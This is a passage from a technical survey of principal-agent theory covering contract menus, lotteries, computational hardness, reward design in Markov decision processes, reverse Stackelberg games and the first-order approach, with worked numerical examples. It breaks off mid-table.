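Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, combined hidden types and hidden actions in one model. The principal announces a rule, and the agent reports a type. Based on the report, the rule determines, possibly at random, the principal's own action and the action she recommends to the agent. The agent sees both and is free to choose a different action. Myerson extended the revelation principle to this setting, so the principal loses nothing by considering only rules that make the agent want to report honestly and follow the recommendation.

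Let π(x, a | θ) be the probability that the rule selects x for the principal and recommends action a after a report of θ. Let V(x, a; θ) be the payoff to an agent of type θ. In the form given by Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, the constraint for every true type θ and every report θ′ is

Σ π(x, a | θ) · V(x, a; θ) ≥ Σ π(x, a | θ′) · max over a′ of V(x, a′; θ)

where both sums run over all x and a. The left side is the payoff from honesty and obedience. The right side is the payoff from reporting θ′ and then choosing the best action, whatever the principal recommended. When θ′ = θ, the constraint covers simple disobedience. If there are finitely many types, actions and choices for the principal, the payoffs are known numbers and only the probabilities are unknown, so she can find the best rule with one linear program.

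The principal can sometimes avoid the joint problem. In a regulation model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a firm's cost depends only on its type and effort, not on luck. Each type can then reach a given cost with only one level of effort, so the model reduces to one of hidden types alone. Chade and Swinkels (2021), in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, allow for luck and solve the problem in two stages. They first find the cheapest way to induce each action from each type at each level of payoff, as if the type were known. They then use those costs in an ordinary screening problem. The example of the veterans and novices shows why this method needs proof, and Chade and Swinkels prove that it gives the right answer in broad settings.

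### One payment rule for each type

In a contract problem, the principal offers a payment rule for each type. Let t(j; θ′) be the payment for outcome j after a report of θ′, q(j | a, θ) the probability of outcome j when type θ takes action a, and c(a, θ) the cost of that action. An agent of type θ who reports θ′ and takes action a gets

U(θ, θ′, a) = Σⱼ q(j | a, θ) · t(j; θ′) − c(a, θ)

The principal chooses an action a(θ) for each type, then finds the payments that minimise her average wage bill subject to

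- U(θ, θ, a(θ)) ≥ U(θ, θ′, a), for all types θ and θ′ and every action a
- t(j; θ) ≥ 0, for every outcome j and type θ

This is a linear program, and with ten types and five actions it has only about 500 incentive constraints. But the principal must solve one program for every way of assigning actions to types. There are 5¹⁰ ways, or almost ten million, and with twenty types there are about 95 trillion.

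When type and effort are both hidden, no efficient algorithm is likely to find the most profitable contracts in general. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) proved that even getting within some fixed percentage of the best profit is NP-hard with as few as five actions, both for menus and for a single contract offered to everyone. *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best menu's profit, however small, even with four outcomes and a limited number of actions. The problem can be solved efficiently if there are only two outcomes or a fixed number of types.

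Instead of using the best menu, a principal can pay every type the same share of the outcome's value. With n actions and one type, a fixed share could earn as little as 1/n of the best profit. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang show that with T equally likely types, all with the same costs, this worst-case fraction shrinks only by a factor of about log T.

### Drawing the contract by lot

Castiglioni and colleagues also found that the computation becomes manageable if the principal can offer lotteries over contracts. The agent picks a lottery, the principal draws a contract from it, and the agent sees that contract before choosing an action.

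Lotteries can also raise the principal's profit, as in this example adapted from *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023). Half the agents are specialists, whose only project is worth 400 to the principal and costs them 360. The rest are generalists, who can produce 50 at no cost or 100 at a cost of 25. A specialist works only for at least 90 per cent of the project's value, and a generalist does the harder work only for at least half. With one fixed share, the principal can earn at most an average of 25 per agent, by offering zero, one half or 90 per cent. A menu of fixed shares is no better, because every agent would choose the highest.

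Suppose the principal instead offers a choice between a certain half share and a lottery that pays a 90 per cent share with a one-in-three chance and nothing otherwise. A generalist gets 50 − 25 = 25 from the half share but only (90 − 25)/3 ≈ 21.7 from the lottery, so he takes the half share. A specialist breaks even with either and, as usual in these models, picks the one the principal prefers, which is the lottery. The principal earns 50 from each generalist and an average of 13.3 from each specialist, so her average profit rises to 31.7.

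The principal has to honour the result of the draw. When a specialist draws nothing, she knows his type, and both could gain if she then offered him slightly more than 90 per cent. But if agents expected that offer, generalists would enter the lottery too.

Lotteries make the computation easier because the principal no longer has to assign exactly one action to each type. Gan and colleagues use the probability of each recommendation, and each payment multiplied by that probability, as the unknowns. This lets them write the objective and the incentive constraints without multiplying unknowns together, so they can solve one convex program instead of the millions of linear ones.

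However, a best lottery may not exist, because the program's solution sometimes includes a recommendation with probability zero whose payment multiplied by its probability is still positive. The principal can only approach this solution by promising ever larger payments with ever smaller probability. Castiglioni and colleagues therefore guarantee her a profit as close as she likes to the upper limit, though a real employer's budget would restrict how large the payments could be.

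Guruganesh and co-authors (2023) show how large the gains can be in specially constructed cases. With three types and n actions, a menu can earn about n times as much as any single contract. With T types and about as many actions, lotteries can earn about T times as much as any ordinary menu. The best lottery may include a share above 100 per cent, which loses the principal money whenever she draws it.

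### Why large menus lose value

Returning to the veterans and novices, the employer's best contracts depend on what she can see.

| What is hidden | Best contracts | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 to a veteran who works, 7 to a novice who works | 56.5 |
| Type only | For those who work, a choice of 12.5 for success or a flat 7 | 56.5 |
| Effort only | 25 for a veteran's success, 14 for a novice's | 51.5 |
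| Both | 25 for anyone's success | 48.75 |

When the principal can see effort, a menu of contracts sorts the workers at no cost. A veteran would lose 3 by working for the flat wage of 7, and a novice would lose 0.75 on average by working for the bonus. When effort is hidden too, the flat wage is useless because anyone could collect it and idle, so she does best by offering a single contract.

Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, prove that this holds whenever there are two outcomes, agents are risk neutral and pay cannot fall below zero. The principal can start with any menu in which no bonus exceeds the value of success and keep only the contract with the highest bonus. Every agent still accepts, because an agent who makes no effort loses nothing. Agents had already chosen the contract that paid them most for the effort they planned,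 so removing options cannot raise their pay for that effort. The higher bonus may also persuade some of them to work harder, and the principal keeps part of the extra value. In the earlier menu, removing the contract for novices cuts a novice's average pay from 13.5 to 12.5 and gets the veterans to work.

With more than two outcomes, the theorem requires all types to agree on which contracts give stronger incentives. If types disagree, a menu of contracts can be worth offering. Suppose some salespeople are better at selling product A and others at selling product B. A salesperson who works sells their better product with probability 1/2, the other with probability 1/4, and otherwise nothing. A salesperson who idles sells each product with probability 1/4. If effort costs 10, the employer can let each person choose between 40 for a sale of A and 40 for a sale of B, at an average cost of 20.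 A single contract would have to pay 40 for either sale, at an average cost of 30. Gottlieb and Moreira use a more general version of this example.

The theorem also fails for agents who dislike risk, because some may need the insurance that a contract with a lower bonus provides. But a single contract is usually still optimal when the condition on incentives is slightly violated.

An earlier paper, *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2011), explains why menus with many contracts give agents so much incentive to lie. Its model has two effort levels and two outcomes, and places no limit on how agents' chances of success with and without effort can differ. When only types are hidden, the principal can reach the first best by paying everyone exactly the cost of their effort. When effort is hidden as well, agents can imitate people quite unlike themselves.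 Suppose effort costs everyone 10, and a veteran who idles has the same 0.4 chance of success as a much weaker worker who tries hard. If the employer pays the weaker worker enough to cover his effort, the veteran can take the same contract, idle and gain at least 10. Getting weak workers to try therefore raises the rent of many stronger ones.

The principal offers agents with low chances of success a constant payment, and they earn no rent and make little effort. If agents are risk-neutral, those just above them all get the same contract, with pay that depends on results, and they earn some rent. Some agents idle even though their pay depends on results. The outcome differs from the first-best even for the most productive agents, whereas in the supplier example the low-cost supplier still made the first-best quantity. If success adds no more than twice the cost of effort, and the distribution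 of types meets a further condition, the best menu has at most three contracts, even though there are infinitely many types.

*Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard with Multidimensional Types* (2017) similarly finds that when agents have private costs and two actions, the principal offers either one contract or two, however many types there are. She also can no longer solve the problem by selling the project to the agent. After the cost of effort, the project is worth 70 to a veteran and 43 to a novice. Even if both could afford it, she would earn 35 on average at a price of 70 and 43 at a price of 43, both less than she gets from the 25 bonus.

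A large menu can still help the principal learn an agent's type. In *Learning in Online Principal-Agent Interactions*, Han, Albert and Xu (2023) show that one choice is usually enough if the menu contains every contract within a small distance of a central one. Each type of agent then chooses the contract that shifts payments towards the outcomes it expects.

### Principals who do more than pay

Myerson's linear program requires the principal to have finitely many options, but a payment can be any amount. Gan and colleagues let the principal choose from any closed convex set, which is one that includes its boundary and any mixture of two available choices. They assume that the agent's payoff is linear in the principal's choice and that mixing choices never hurts the principal on average. The agent must still have finitely many types and actions.

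They prove that the principal needs at most one choice for each combination of report and recommendation. If a rule used several, she could replace them with their average. An obedient agent would get the same payoff as before. A disobedient agent would do no better, because it would have to pick one action in response to the average instead of a separate action for each choice.

This model covers several problems that researchers had studied separately. In a contract, the principal chooses payments. In Bayesian persuasion, she chooses what information to reveal to someone who then acts on it. In a Stackelberg game, she commits to probabilities for her own moves and the agent responds, as when a security service randomises its patrols. Gan and colleagues compare how hard it is to find the best rule under different limits on what her choice may depend on.

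| Problem | Report and recommendation | Report only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Efficient | Hard | Hard |
| Persuasion | Efficient | Trivial, as she reveals nothing | Hard |
| Stackelberg games | Efficient | Hard | Hard |

In all three problems, a computer can efficiently find the best rule of the most flexible kind. But these rules are also the hardest to use, because the principal must randomise as promised and the agent must understand the rule. The table therefore does not show that real principals should use them.

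### Contracts learned for carbon farming

When a problem is too complicated for these methods, researchers can have a computer learn a contract by trial and error. *Learning Principal-Agent Contracts for Equitable Smallholder Carbon Farming* (Bharadwaj and Narahari, 2026) does this for a simulated company that pays farmers to store carbon in their soil and sells the resulting credits at $60 a tonne. Each simulation covered five seasons and 100 farmers with 1 to 10 hectares each, with costs and yields chosen to resemble Indian rice farming. Farmers knew their own costs and chose how much effort to put into each practice, but the company could not see their costs or their effort.

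The company offered everyone the same contract, which it could change each season. The contract set a payment per hectare for each farming practice, a payment per tonne of carbon stored, and the farmer's share of the cost of measuring the carbon. In 25 separate runs, a reinforcement-learning program adjusted these terms to maximise profit.

Measurement cost $300 per farm plus an amount that grew more slowly than the farm's area. The total came to about $215 a hectare on a 2-hectare farm and $70 on a 10-hectare one, so small farms would be less likely to join even under an ideal scheme. To allow for this, Bharadwaj and Narahari compared the learned contract with a benchmark in which farmers received the full carbon price and paid the full cost of measurement.

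| Farm size | Adoption in the benchmark | Adoption under the learned contract | Share of benchmark adoption achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 hectares | 19.4% | 1.7% | 8.2% |
| 4–7 hectares | 68.7% | 16.5% | 23.8% |
| 7–10 hectares | 88.1% | 77.3% | 87.7% |

Bharadwaj and Narahari blame the combination of profit-seeking and a single contract, because a payment high enough to attract small farms would also go to every hectare of the large farms that had already joined. When they made measurement costs proportional to area, keeping the total across all farms the same, the company achieved about 78 per cent of benchmark adoption in every size group. Its profit fell by about 10 per cent, so it would not choose to make this change.

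The experiment shows that the fixed measurement cost causes the gap, but it doesn't test the role of the single contract, because the company could not offer a menu. Hidden information also doesn't prevent the company from offering small farms better terms, since a company that pays by the hectare must know how large each farm is.

With costs hidden, the company captured 62 per cent of the benchmark's value when effort was hidden too, but only 57 per cent when it was not. This seems to contradict the theory, but the simulation forced every farmer to make the full effort in the runs without hidden effort. In one of the study's examples, a farmer loses $6.44 a hectare by adopting a practice at full effort, and the company pays $3 for adopting it. The farmer refuses if full effort is required, but accepts if a fifth of the effort is allowed, because the loss is then only $1.29, and the farm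 still stores some carbon. A company that could see effort and choose how much to require could have asked for a fifth. The comparison therefore shows that partial effort can be worth buying, not that a principal gains from being unable to see effort.

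## Setting up reward design, and how it differs from a contract

The suppliers and workers in the earlier sections made one choice after signing, but a driver crossing a city makes many, and each turn affects which roads he can take next. In reward design, the principal decides where along the way to add payments to the agent's own reward and how large to make them, and the agent plans its whole course of action around these payments.

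### The agent's problem and the principal's

The standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of

- a set S of states, which are the situations the agent may be in
- a set A(s) of actions open to the agent in state s
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′
- the reward R(s, a) that the agent gets for taking action a in state s

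"Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π gives the agent's action in every state, possibly at random. The agent's objective is to maximize the average total reward. The total may cover a fixed number of steps or run forever, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

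Let V(s) be the most the agent can expect to collect from state s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be what it can expect if it takes action a first and then chooses as well as it can. Then

- Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over the next states s′
- V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the actions in A(s)

If the number of steps is fixed, γ can be 1, and the agent can solve these equations by working backwards from the last step.

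The principal has her own reward function, G(s, a). She announces a payment x(s, a) ≥ 0 for each action in each state, and the agent then plans with R + x instead of R. She must choose x within her budget so that the agent's best policy under R + x gives her the highest average total of G. The agent's optimisation problem is therefore nested inside the principal's, and large cases are hard to compute.

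*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a navigation app such as Waze. The app's operator may want drivers to try little-used roads or pass businesses that have paid for advertising, and can offer them coupons for doing so.

### A route with a fork

Suppose a driver can take route A, which is worth 5 to him, or route B, which leads to a fork. At the fork, road C is worth 1 to him and road D is worth 3. Road C passes the principal's shop, which is worth 10 to her. She gains nothing from A or D. The journey is short, so γ = 1.

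Without payments, the driver would choose D at the fork. Route B is therefore worth 3 to him, and he takes A.

| Route | Worth to the principal | Worth to the driver | With 4 paid for taking C | With 4 paid for entering B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B, then C | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B, then D | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

A payment of 4 on C makes C as good for the agent as A and better than D, so he drives past the shop. If the principal instead offers the 4 for entering B, the agent collects it and turns onto D. A larger payment for entering B would not help, because it adds the same amount to both C and D, so D would still be worth 2 more to him.

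She can still pay part of the money early. If she offers 2 for entering B and 2 for taking C, the driver again gets 5 from passing the shop. She has to hold back at least 2 until the fork, because he prefers D by that much once he is there. If he discounts later rewards with γ = 0.9, road C is worth only 0.9(1 + x) to him at the start, so a single payment x on C has to be at least 4.56.

A payment of exactly 4 leaves him indifferent between A and C. Ben-Porat and colleagues make the usual assumption in contract theory, that he then does what the principal prefers. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) start from the same assumption in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*. Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) assume the opposite in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, so their principal would have to offer slightly more than 4. The extra is trivial, but she would get nothing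 from an offer of 3.99 and 10 from an offer of 4.01.

### Payments that change nothing

Suppose the principal pays the driver 2 for entering B, then takes 2 back at the fork whichever road he chooses. Every route is worth the same to him as before, so he still takes A. This is an example of potential-based shaping. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and pays

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

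whenever the agent moves from s to s′. In the example, Φ is 2 at the fork and 0 everywhere else. When γ = 1, the payments along a route add up to the potential at its end minus the potential at its start. If all routes have the same start and end, they all gain the same amount.

Wu and colleagues trace this result to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who proved that potential-based payments never change which policies are best. They also proved that any other kind of payment will change the best policy for some choice of rewards and transition probabilities.

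Engineers who train software agents use rewards of this kind to help the agent find a good policy sooner without changing which policy is best. For instance, they may reward it for getting closer to its goal. A principal who wants different behaviour, as the shop owner does, should avoid such payments. If she paid the driver 1 on arrival whatever route he took, she would spend money and he would still take route A.

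The principal does not have to distinguish between two possible reward functions for the agent that differ only by potential-based terms, because any given payments lead to the same best policies under both. But two reward functions can produce the same behaviour without payments and still require different payments. If every route were worth twice as much to the driver, he would take A as before, but the payment on C would have to be 8 instead of 4. For this reason, as Zhang and Parkes (2008) point out in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, it is not enough to find some reward function that fits the agent's past behaviour. Ma, Han and Hemida (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, analyse when the same payments remain best for two reward functions of this kind.

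### Comparing it with a contract

The route example is almost an ordinary contract. Taking A corresponds to refusing the offer, so 1 + x ≥ 5 is the participation constraint, and 1 + x ≥ 3 is the incentive constraint at the fork. But reward design usually differs from contract design in several ways.

| | Standard contract | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| What the principal observes | Outcomes only, in moral hazard; everything except the type, in adverse selection | States and actions |
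| What payments depend on | The outcome or the quantity delivered | The action taken in each state |
| How payments count | She subtracts them from her payoff | They must fit a budget, and she often doesn't subtract them |
| Freedom to refuse | A participation constraint | Usually no separate constraint, but payments cannot be negative |
| The agent's type | Known in moral hazard; hidden in adverse selection, with a known prior | Known in the basic version; otherwise hidden, often with no prior |
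| What the agent chooses | An action or a contract from a menu | A policy for every state |

A principal who can pay for actions avoids the usual cost of moral hazard. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies an MDP in which the principal can pay only for outcomes. In one of its examples, an action that costs the agent 0.8 produces a good outcome with probability 0.9, while a free action produces it with probability 0.1. The good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. If she could see the action, she could pay 0.8 for the costly one. If she sees only the outcome and cannot impose fines, she has to pay 1 for a good outcome to induce the costly action. For a single choice of this kind, average pay is then 0.9, so the agent keeps a rent of 0.1, like the worker who could not pay fines.

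Over many steps, such rents can also distort earlier choices. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a far-sighted agent may choose an action that is worse for it now to reach states where it expects more rent later.

Actions are often hidden in practice. In *A Perspective on Incentive Design*, Ratliff, Dong and colleagues describe electricity companies that reward households for using less power at peak times. The companies often cannot see how households use their batteries, and some households exaggerate their normal consumption to earn a larger reward. Treating this as reward design would assume away much of the difficulty.

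Ben-Porat and colleagues use the budget to limit the sum of all payments on offer, including any the agent never collects, while Zhang and Parkes use it to limit the principal's expected payment. Suppose an accident closes route B before the fork one time in five, leaving the driver with only what he received for entering. The principal could offer 5.25 for taking C, or 2.6 for entering B and another 2 for taking C. Either way she pays 4.2 on average, and no cheaper scheme works. But the first scheme's offers total 5.25 and the second's total 4.6, which is the lowest possible total. With a budget of 4.5, she can therefore bring the driver past her shop under Zhang and Parkes's rule but not under Ben-Porat and colleagues' rule.

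A budget also changes what the shop owner aims for. If C were worth only 3 to her, she would not pay 4 for it out of her own profit, but she would if someone had given her a budget of 4 that she could not use for anything else.

The ban on negative payments largely serves the purpose of a participation constraint, as it did for the worker who could not pay fines. If the principal could fine the driver 4 for taking A and 2 for taking D, all three routes would be worth 1 to him, and he would pass her shop without her paying anything. But the ban does not protect an agent that would rather leave altogether, so a modeller who wants to allow for leaving must include it among the actions.

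Planning over many steps also makes a payment's effect harder to predict. The payment on C changes the driver's choice at the start of the journey, well before he reaches C. The payment on B fails because he can take the money and then choose a road the principal didn't want. She therefore has to check which choices remain open after each payment, whereas in the earlier contract examples she had to compare one intended action with its alternatives.

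### What a rational agent leaves the principal

In *Optimal Robust Subsidy Policies for Irrational Agent in Principal-Agent MDPs*, Hu and Tao (2026) first consider an agent that always chooses its best policy. They show that the principal's best subsidy then leads to the policy that maximises social welfare, the sum of her utility and the agent's. In the route example, this sum is 5 for A, 11 for C and 3 for D, so C is best by this measure too.

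A short argument explains why this happens when the principal knows the agent's reward, sees its actions, counts payments as a cost and has enough money. Let V₀ and Q₀ be the agent's values without any payments. For each action a in the policy she wants, she offers

x(s, a) = V₀(s) − Q₀(s, a)

This is what the agent gives up by taking that action instead of its best one. In the route example, she offers 5 − 3 = 2 for entering B and 3 − 1 = 2 for taking C, the split described earlier. Each action she wants is then as good for the agent as its best alternative, so it is willing to follow her policy throughout.

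The agent gets 5, as it would have without payments, and the principal gets 11 − 5 = 6. She cannot leave the agent with less than 5, because it can always ignore the payments and take A. Since the agent's share is fixed, she does best by making the total as large as possible. Ben-Porat and colleagues use the same observation in one of their algorithms, where an agent that responds as well as it can gains nothing from an efficiently designed bonus.

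The payments cancel out of the total because whatever the principal loses, the agent gains. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) defines welfare the same way, using the example of an insurer that offers clients discounts. Maximising welfare therefore doesn't guarantee a fair division of the gain. The principal takes the whole gain of 6, just as the homeowner did when she could watch her painter.

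The result also depends on counting payments as a cost. If C were worth 3 to the shop owner, the total for C would be 4, less than the 5 for A. A principal who pays out of her own profit would leave the driver on A, but a principal who has to spend a fixed budget of 4 would send him past her shop and reduce the total by 1. If the principal did not know the agent's reward, she might also have to leave the agent a rent, as the manufacturer did with her low-cost supplier.

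### From control theory to policy teaching

Control theory, the engineering study of how to steer systems over time, has its own version of this problem. It starts from the Stackelberg game, in which the principal is the "leader" and the agent is the "follower". In *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981) examined a "reversed" version in which the leader still announces her strategy first but acts second, so her action can depend on what the follower did.

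The solution has three steps. The leader first works out what both players would do if the follower cared only about her payoff. She then announces a rule under which she plays her part of that plan if the follower plays his, and changes her action if he doesn't. Finally, she sets the size of those changes so that the follower does best by keeping to the plan. When such a rule exists, she does as well as if she controlled both players. The follower might not believe a threat of a severe penalty, because carrying it out could hurt the leader too.

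Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, use a game that illustrates the method. In one version of it, two people share a job of size 8. The leader does an amount u and the follower an amount v. Their costs are

- Leader: (8 − u − v)² + 2u² + 2v²
- Follower: (8 − u − v)² + v²

The leader would like each of them to do 2, in which case her cost would be 32. If she fixes her own amount at 2, the follower does 3, because his effort adds less to his cost than to hers. Her cost is then 35, and no other fixed amount would bring it below about 34.9. Suppose she instead announces that she will do u = 3 − v/2. The follower's cost becomes (5 − v/2)² + v², which is lowest at v = 2. She then also does 2 and reaches her ideal cost of 32.

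*Reverse Stackelberg games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) lists road tolls and electricity prices among the applications of these games. A toll schedule is a rule for what the road authority will charge after the driver has chosen a road.

The leader can write this rule only if she knows the size of the job and the follower's costs. Ratliff and colleagues say that control theorists usually give the designer reliable information that nobody can manipulate, which lets them avoid both moral hazard and adverse selection. Güçlü and colleagues think this is rarely realistic. In their model, only the follower knows the size of the job.

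Zhang and Parkes brought the idea to MDPs in 2008 under the name "policy teaching". In one of their examples, a teacher with a limited supply of gold stars wants a student to develop better study habits. They attach payments to states and limit both the size of each payment and the expected total. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes then extended the approach to changes other than payments, such as rearranging a website or putting obstacles in a robot's way.

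Researchers have since used more names for this problem. Ma and colleagues treat "incentive design", "model design" and "environment design" as names for the same problem in MDPs. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the model to a leader with several followers, each of whom plans separately. The leader can offer each follower a different payment for every action in every state, but her own payoff depends on their combined actions.

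### Is an unknown reward adverse selection?

Researchers disagree about how reward design relates to moral hazard and adverse selection. Wu and colleagues say that it typically involves neither. Savas and colleagues compare an unknown agent reward to adverse selection. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) calls it adverse selection. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the principal knows.

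| Source | What the principal knows about the agent's reward at the start | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A model of it, which may be slightly wrong | Typically neither problem |
| Savas and colleagues | A finite list of possible reward functions, with no prior | Similar to adverse selection |
| Dogan and colleagues | Only that the average reward for each action lies within some range | Adverse selection |

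Savas and colleagues consider a retailer that offers discounts to a customer. The retailer may have sorted past customers into a few groups, or types, and worked out what each likes, but it doesn't know which type this customer is. It wants the customer to buy a certain set of products, whatever the customer's type, and to keep the cost as low as possible for the most expensive type.

One application that Dogan and colleagues describe is a clinic that pays patients to take their medicine. The clinic can often see whether a patient takes it, but not how much the patient suffers from side effects or values better health. It has no list of possible patient types to choose from, so it has to estimate both from how the patient responds to different payments. The model is simpler than an MDP in one respect, because the patient chooses from the same set of actions each time and does not plan ahead.

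Both fit the definition of adverse selection used since the first section, which does not require a finite number of types or a prior. Wu and colleagues' statement is also correct for the problems it describes, in which the principal sees the agent's actions and knows the agent's reward, perhaps with small errors.

Savas and colleagues' retailer cannot use the earlier solution to adverse selection, however. The manufacturer in the supplier example needed a prior to decide how far to cut the high-cost order, and the retailer has none. The manufacturer also let the supplier choose from a menu, whereas the retailer makes the same offers to every type until the customer's choices give it a reason to change them.

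Zhang and Parkes distinguished their work from economics differently, writing that principal-agent theory deals mainly with hidden actions and mostly assumes that the agent's preferences are known. Their description overlooks the large literature on screening.

Zhang, Chen and Parkes argued instead that repeated interaction lets the principal overcome the problem of private information. They mostly assume that the agent responds to the current payments without considering how its response will affect later ones. Without that assumption, a driver who would pass the shop for 4 might refuse for a while, hoping the owner will decide he needs 6.

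## When the agent has infinitely many strategies

In the earlier contract problems, the agent had a finite list of actions, and the principal wrote one incentive constraint for each alternative. That is impossible if a worker can choose any level of effort, or if a planning agent can choose its actions at random with any probabilities. The principal already had infinitely many choices, since a payment can be any amount.

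The difficulty this causes depends on how the agent's options are related. When effort varies smoothly, a single condition can sometimes replace all the incentive constraints. When the agent can produce any distribution of outcomes, the principal has almost no choice about the contract, which makes it easier to find. A planning agent's infinitely many policies reduce to a small linear program, but the principal's problem remains hard.

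### One condition instead of infinitely many

Suppose a worker can choose any probability of success p between 0 and 1, at a cost of 50p². Success is worth 100 to the employer, who pays a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. The worker gains bp − 50p² on average. If the employer wants p = 1/2, the worker's gain at 1/2 must be at least as large as at every other p, which imposes infinitely many constraints.

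The gain is a curve with a single peak, so the employer only has to put the peak at 1/2. The slope of the curve is b − 100p, which is zero at p = 1/2 if b = 50. Economists call this shortcut the first-order approach, and Grossman and Hart's method replaced it. Here, inducing any p takes a bonus of 100p, so the employer's profit is p(100 − 100p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where she earns 25.

The shortcut can fail if the curve has more than one peak. James Mirrlees showed this with an example in work that circulated from 1975. Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026) analyse the example again in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*. In the example, the principal chooses a number x and the agent responds with a number y.

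- The principal's loss is (x − 2)² + (y − 1)², so she would like x = 2 and y = 1.
- The agent's payoff is x·e^(−(y+1)²) + e^(−(y−1)²).

The agent's payoff has two peaks, one near y = −1 that is about x high and one near y = 1 that is about 1 high. The agent chooses the higher peak, which is the one near y = 1 if x is below 1 and the one near y = −1 if x is above 1. The first-order approach only requires y to be at a flat point of the payoff curve, so it allows the principal to assume that the agent chooses the lower peak.

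| | x | y | Agent's payoff | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the first-order approach | 1.99 | 0.895 | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| What the agent would really do | 1.99 | −0.98 | 2.01 | 3.92 |
| True best choice | 1 | 0.957 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

A principal who trusted the shortcut would expect almost no loss, but her actual loss would be nearly four times the smallest she could have achieved. Checking every solution of the simplified problem would not help, because the true best choice is not among them. In the simplified problem, she can always improve on that choice by raising x slightly. Bai and colleagues recover it by comparing it only with values of x on one side, here x ≤ 1, where the first-order condition correctly describes what the agent does. They show that this one-sided method applies to a large class of principal-agent problems.

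### When the shortcut is safe

Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, gave two conditions that together make the shortcut valid. The first is the monotone likelihood ratio, which means higher output is always stronger evidence of effort. The second is that the probability of output falling below any given level is a convex function of effort, so each extra hour of work reduces the risk of missing a target by less than the hour before.

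The first condition makes pay rise with output. The agent's average utility from pay is then the utility of the lowest payment plus the increase in utility from each step up in pay, multiplied by the probability of reaching the output that earns it. The second condition means that each additional unit of effort raises these probabilities by less. If the disutility of effort rises at least proportionally with effort, the agent's payoff is concave in effort and cannot have a second, higher peak.

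The second condition is very restrictive. Suppose output is normally distributed around effort. While average output is below a target, each extra unit of effort raises the chance of reaching it by more than the last, so the condition fails. Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, also objected that Rogerson's conditions do not work when the principal observes more than one relevant measure of performance. Much of the literature on which signals to use in a contract deals with that case.

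Recent work suggests that the shortcut is safer than these conditions imply. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, study an agent who dislikes risk and cannot receive less than zero. Where pay is positive, the first-order approach gives the rule

1/u′(w₀ + w(y)) = λ + μs(y)

Here w₀ is the agent's initial wealth, w(y) is the pay for output y, and s(y) is the proportional change in the probability of y from a little more effort. The formula is the same as the earlier rule for two effort levels, except that s(y) replaces the likelihood-ratio term. If utility is logarithmic and output is normally distributed, the agent gets nothing below a certain output and a fixed share of everything above it, like the holder of a stock option.

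Such a contract can tempt the agent to make no effort at all. If the agent has poor alternatives elsewhere, the principal can set the threshold close to the output she wants. A slightly lazier agent then loses pay, but one who makes no effort may be better off because he saves the whole cost of effort. If the agent has better alternatives, the principal must also pay something for mediocre results, which lowers the threshold and removes the second peak in his payoff.

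Azevedo and Wolff prove that, under certain conditions on risk aversion and the distribution of output, the first-order approach is valid whenever the agent's outside option is good enough. In one example, the agent has $50,000 in savings and his output has a standard deviation of $50,000. The approach fails when his outside option is equivalent to losing $1,000, but works for every positive value they plot. They find a similar pattern across 25 sets of assumptions, except when output follows a distribution with very fat tails. The theorem holds the intended effort fixed, so it does not fully cover cases where the principal also chooses how much effort to ask for.

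In practice, a principal can use the shortcut and then check the answer. Azevedo and Wolff's algorithm solves the simplified problem, finds the action that would tempt the agent most under the resulting contract, adds a constraint against that action, and repeats. In their tests, this took 3 to 14 milliseconds. The algorithm might never finish in some cases, so they also use a slower method that divides effort and output into grids and solves a finite convex program.

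### Rare and extreme punishments

Mirrlees's scheme of a flat wage with rare, extreme punishments can approach the first best because the tail of the normal distribution thins out quickly.

Suppose output equals effort plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and a small increase in effort lowers the agent's utility at a rate of 1. The principal punishes any output more than z standard deviations below the level she expects. Let Φ be the probability of such an output and φ the rate at which extra effort reduces that probability. To make the agent willing to work, the punishment must lower his utility by 1/φ. His average loss from it is therefore Φ/φ, which shrinks towards zero as z grows.

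| Cutoff, in standard deviations below expected output | Chance of punishment | Punishment, in utility | Average loss to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 18.5 | 0.42 |
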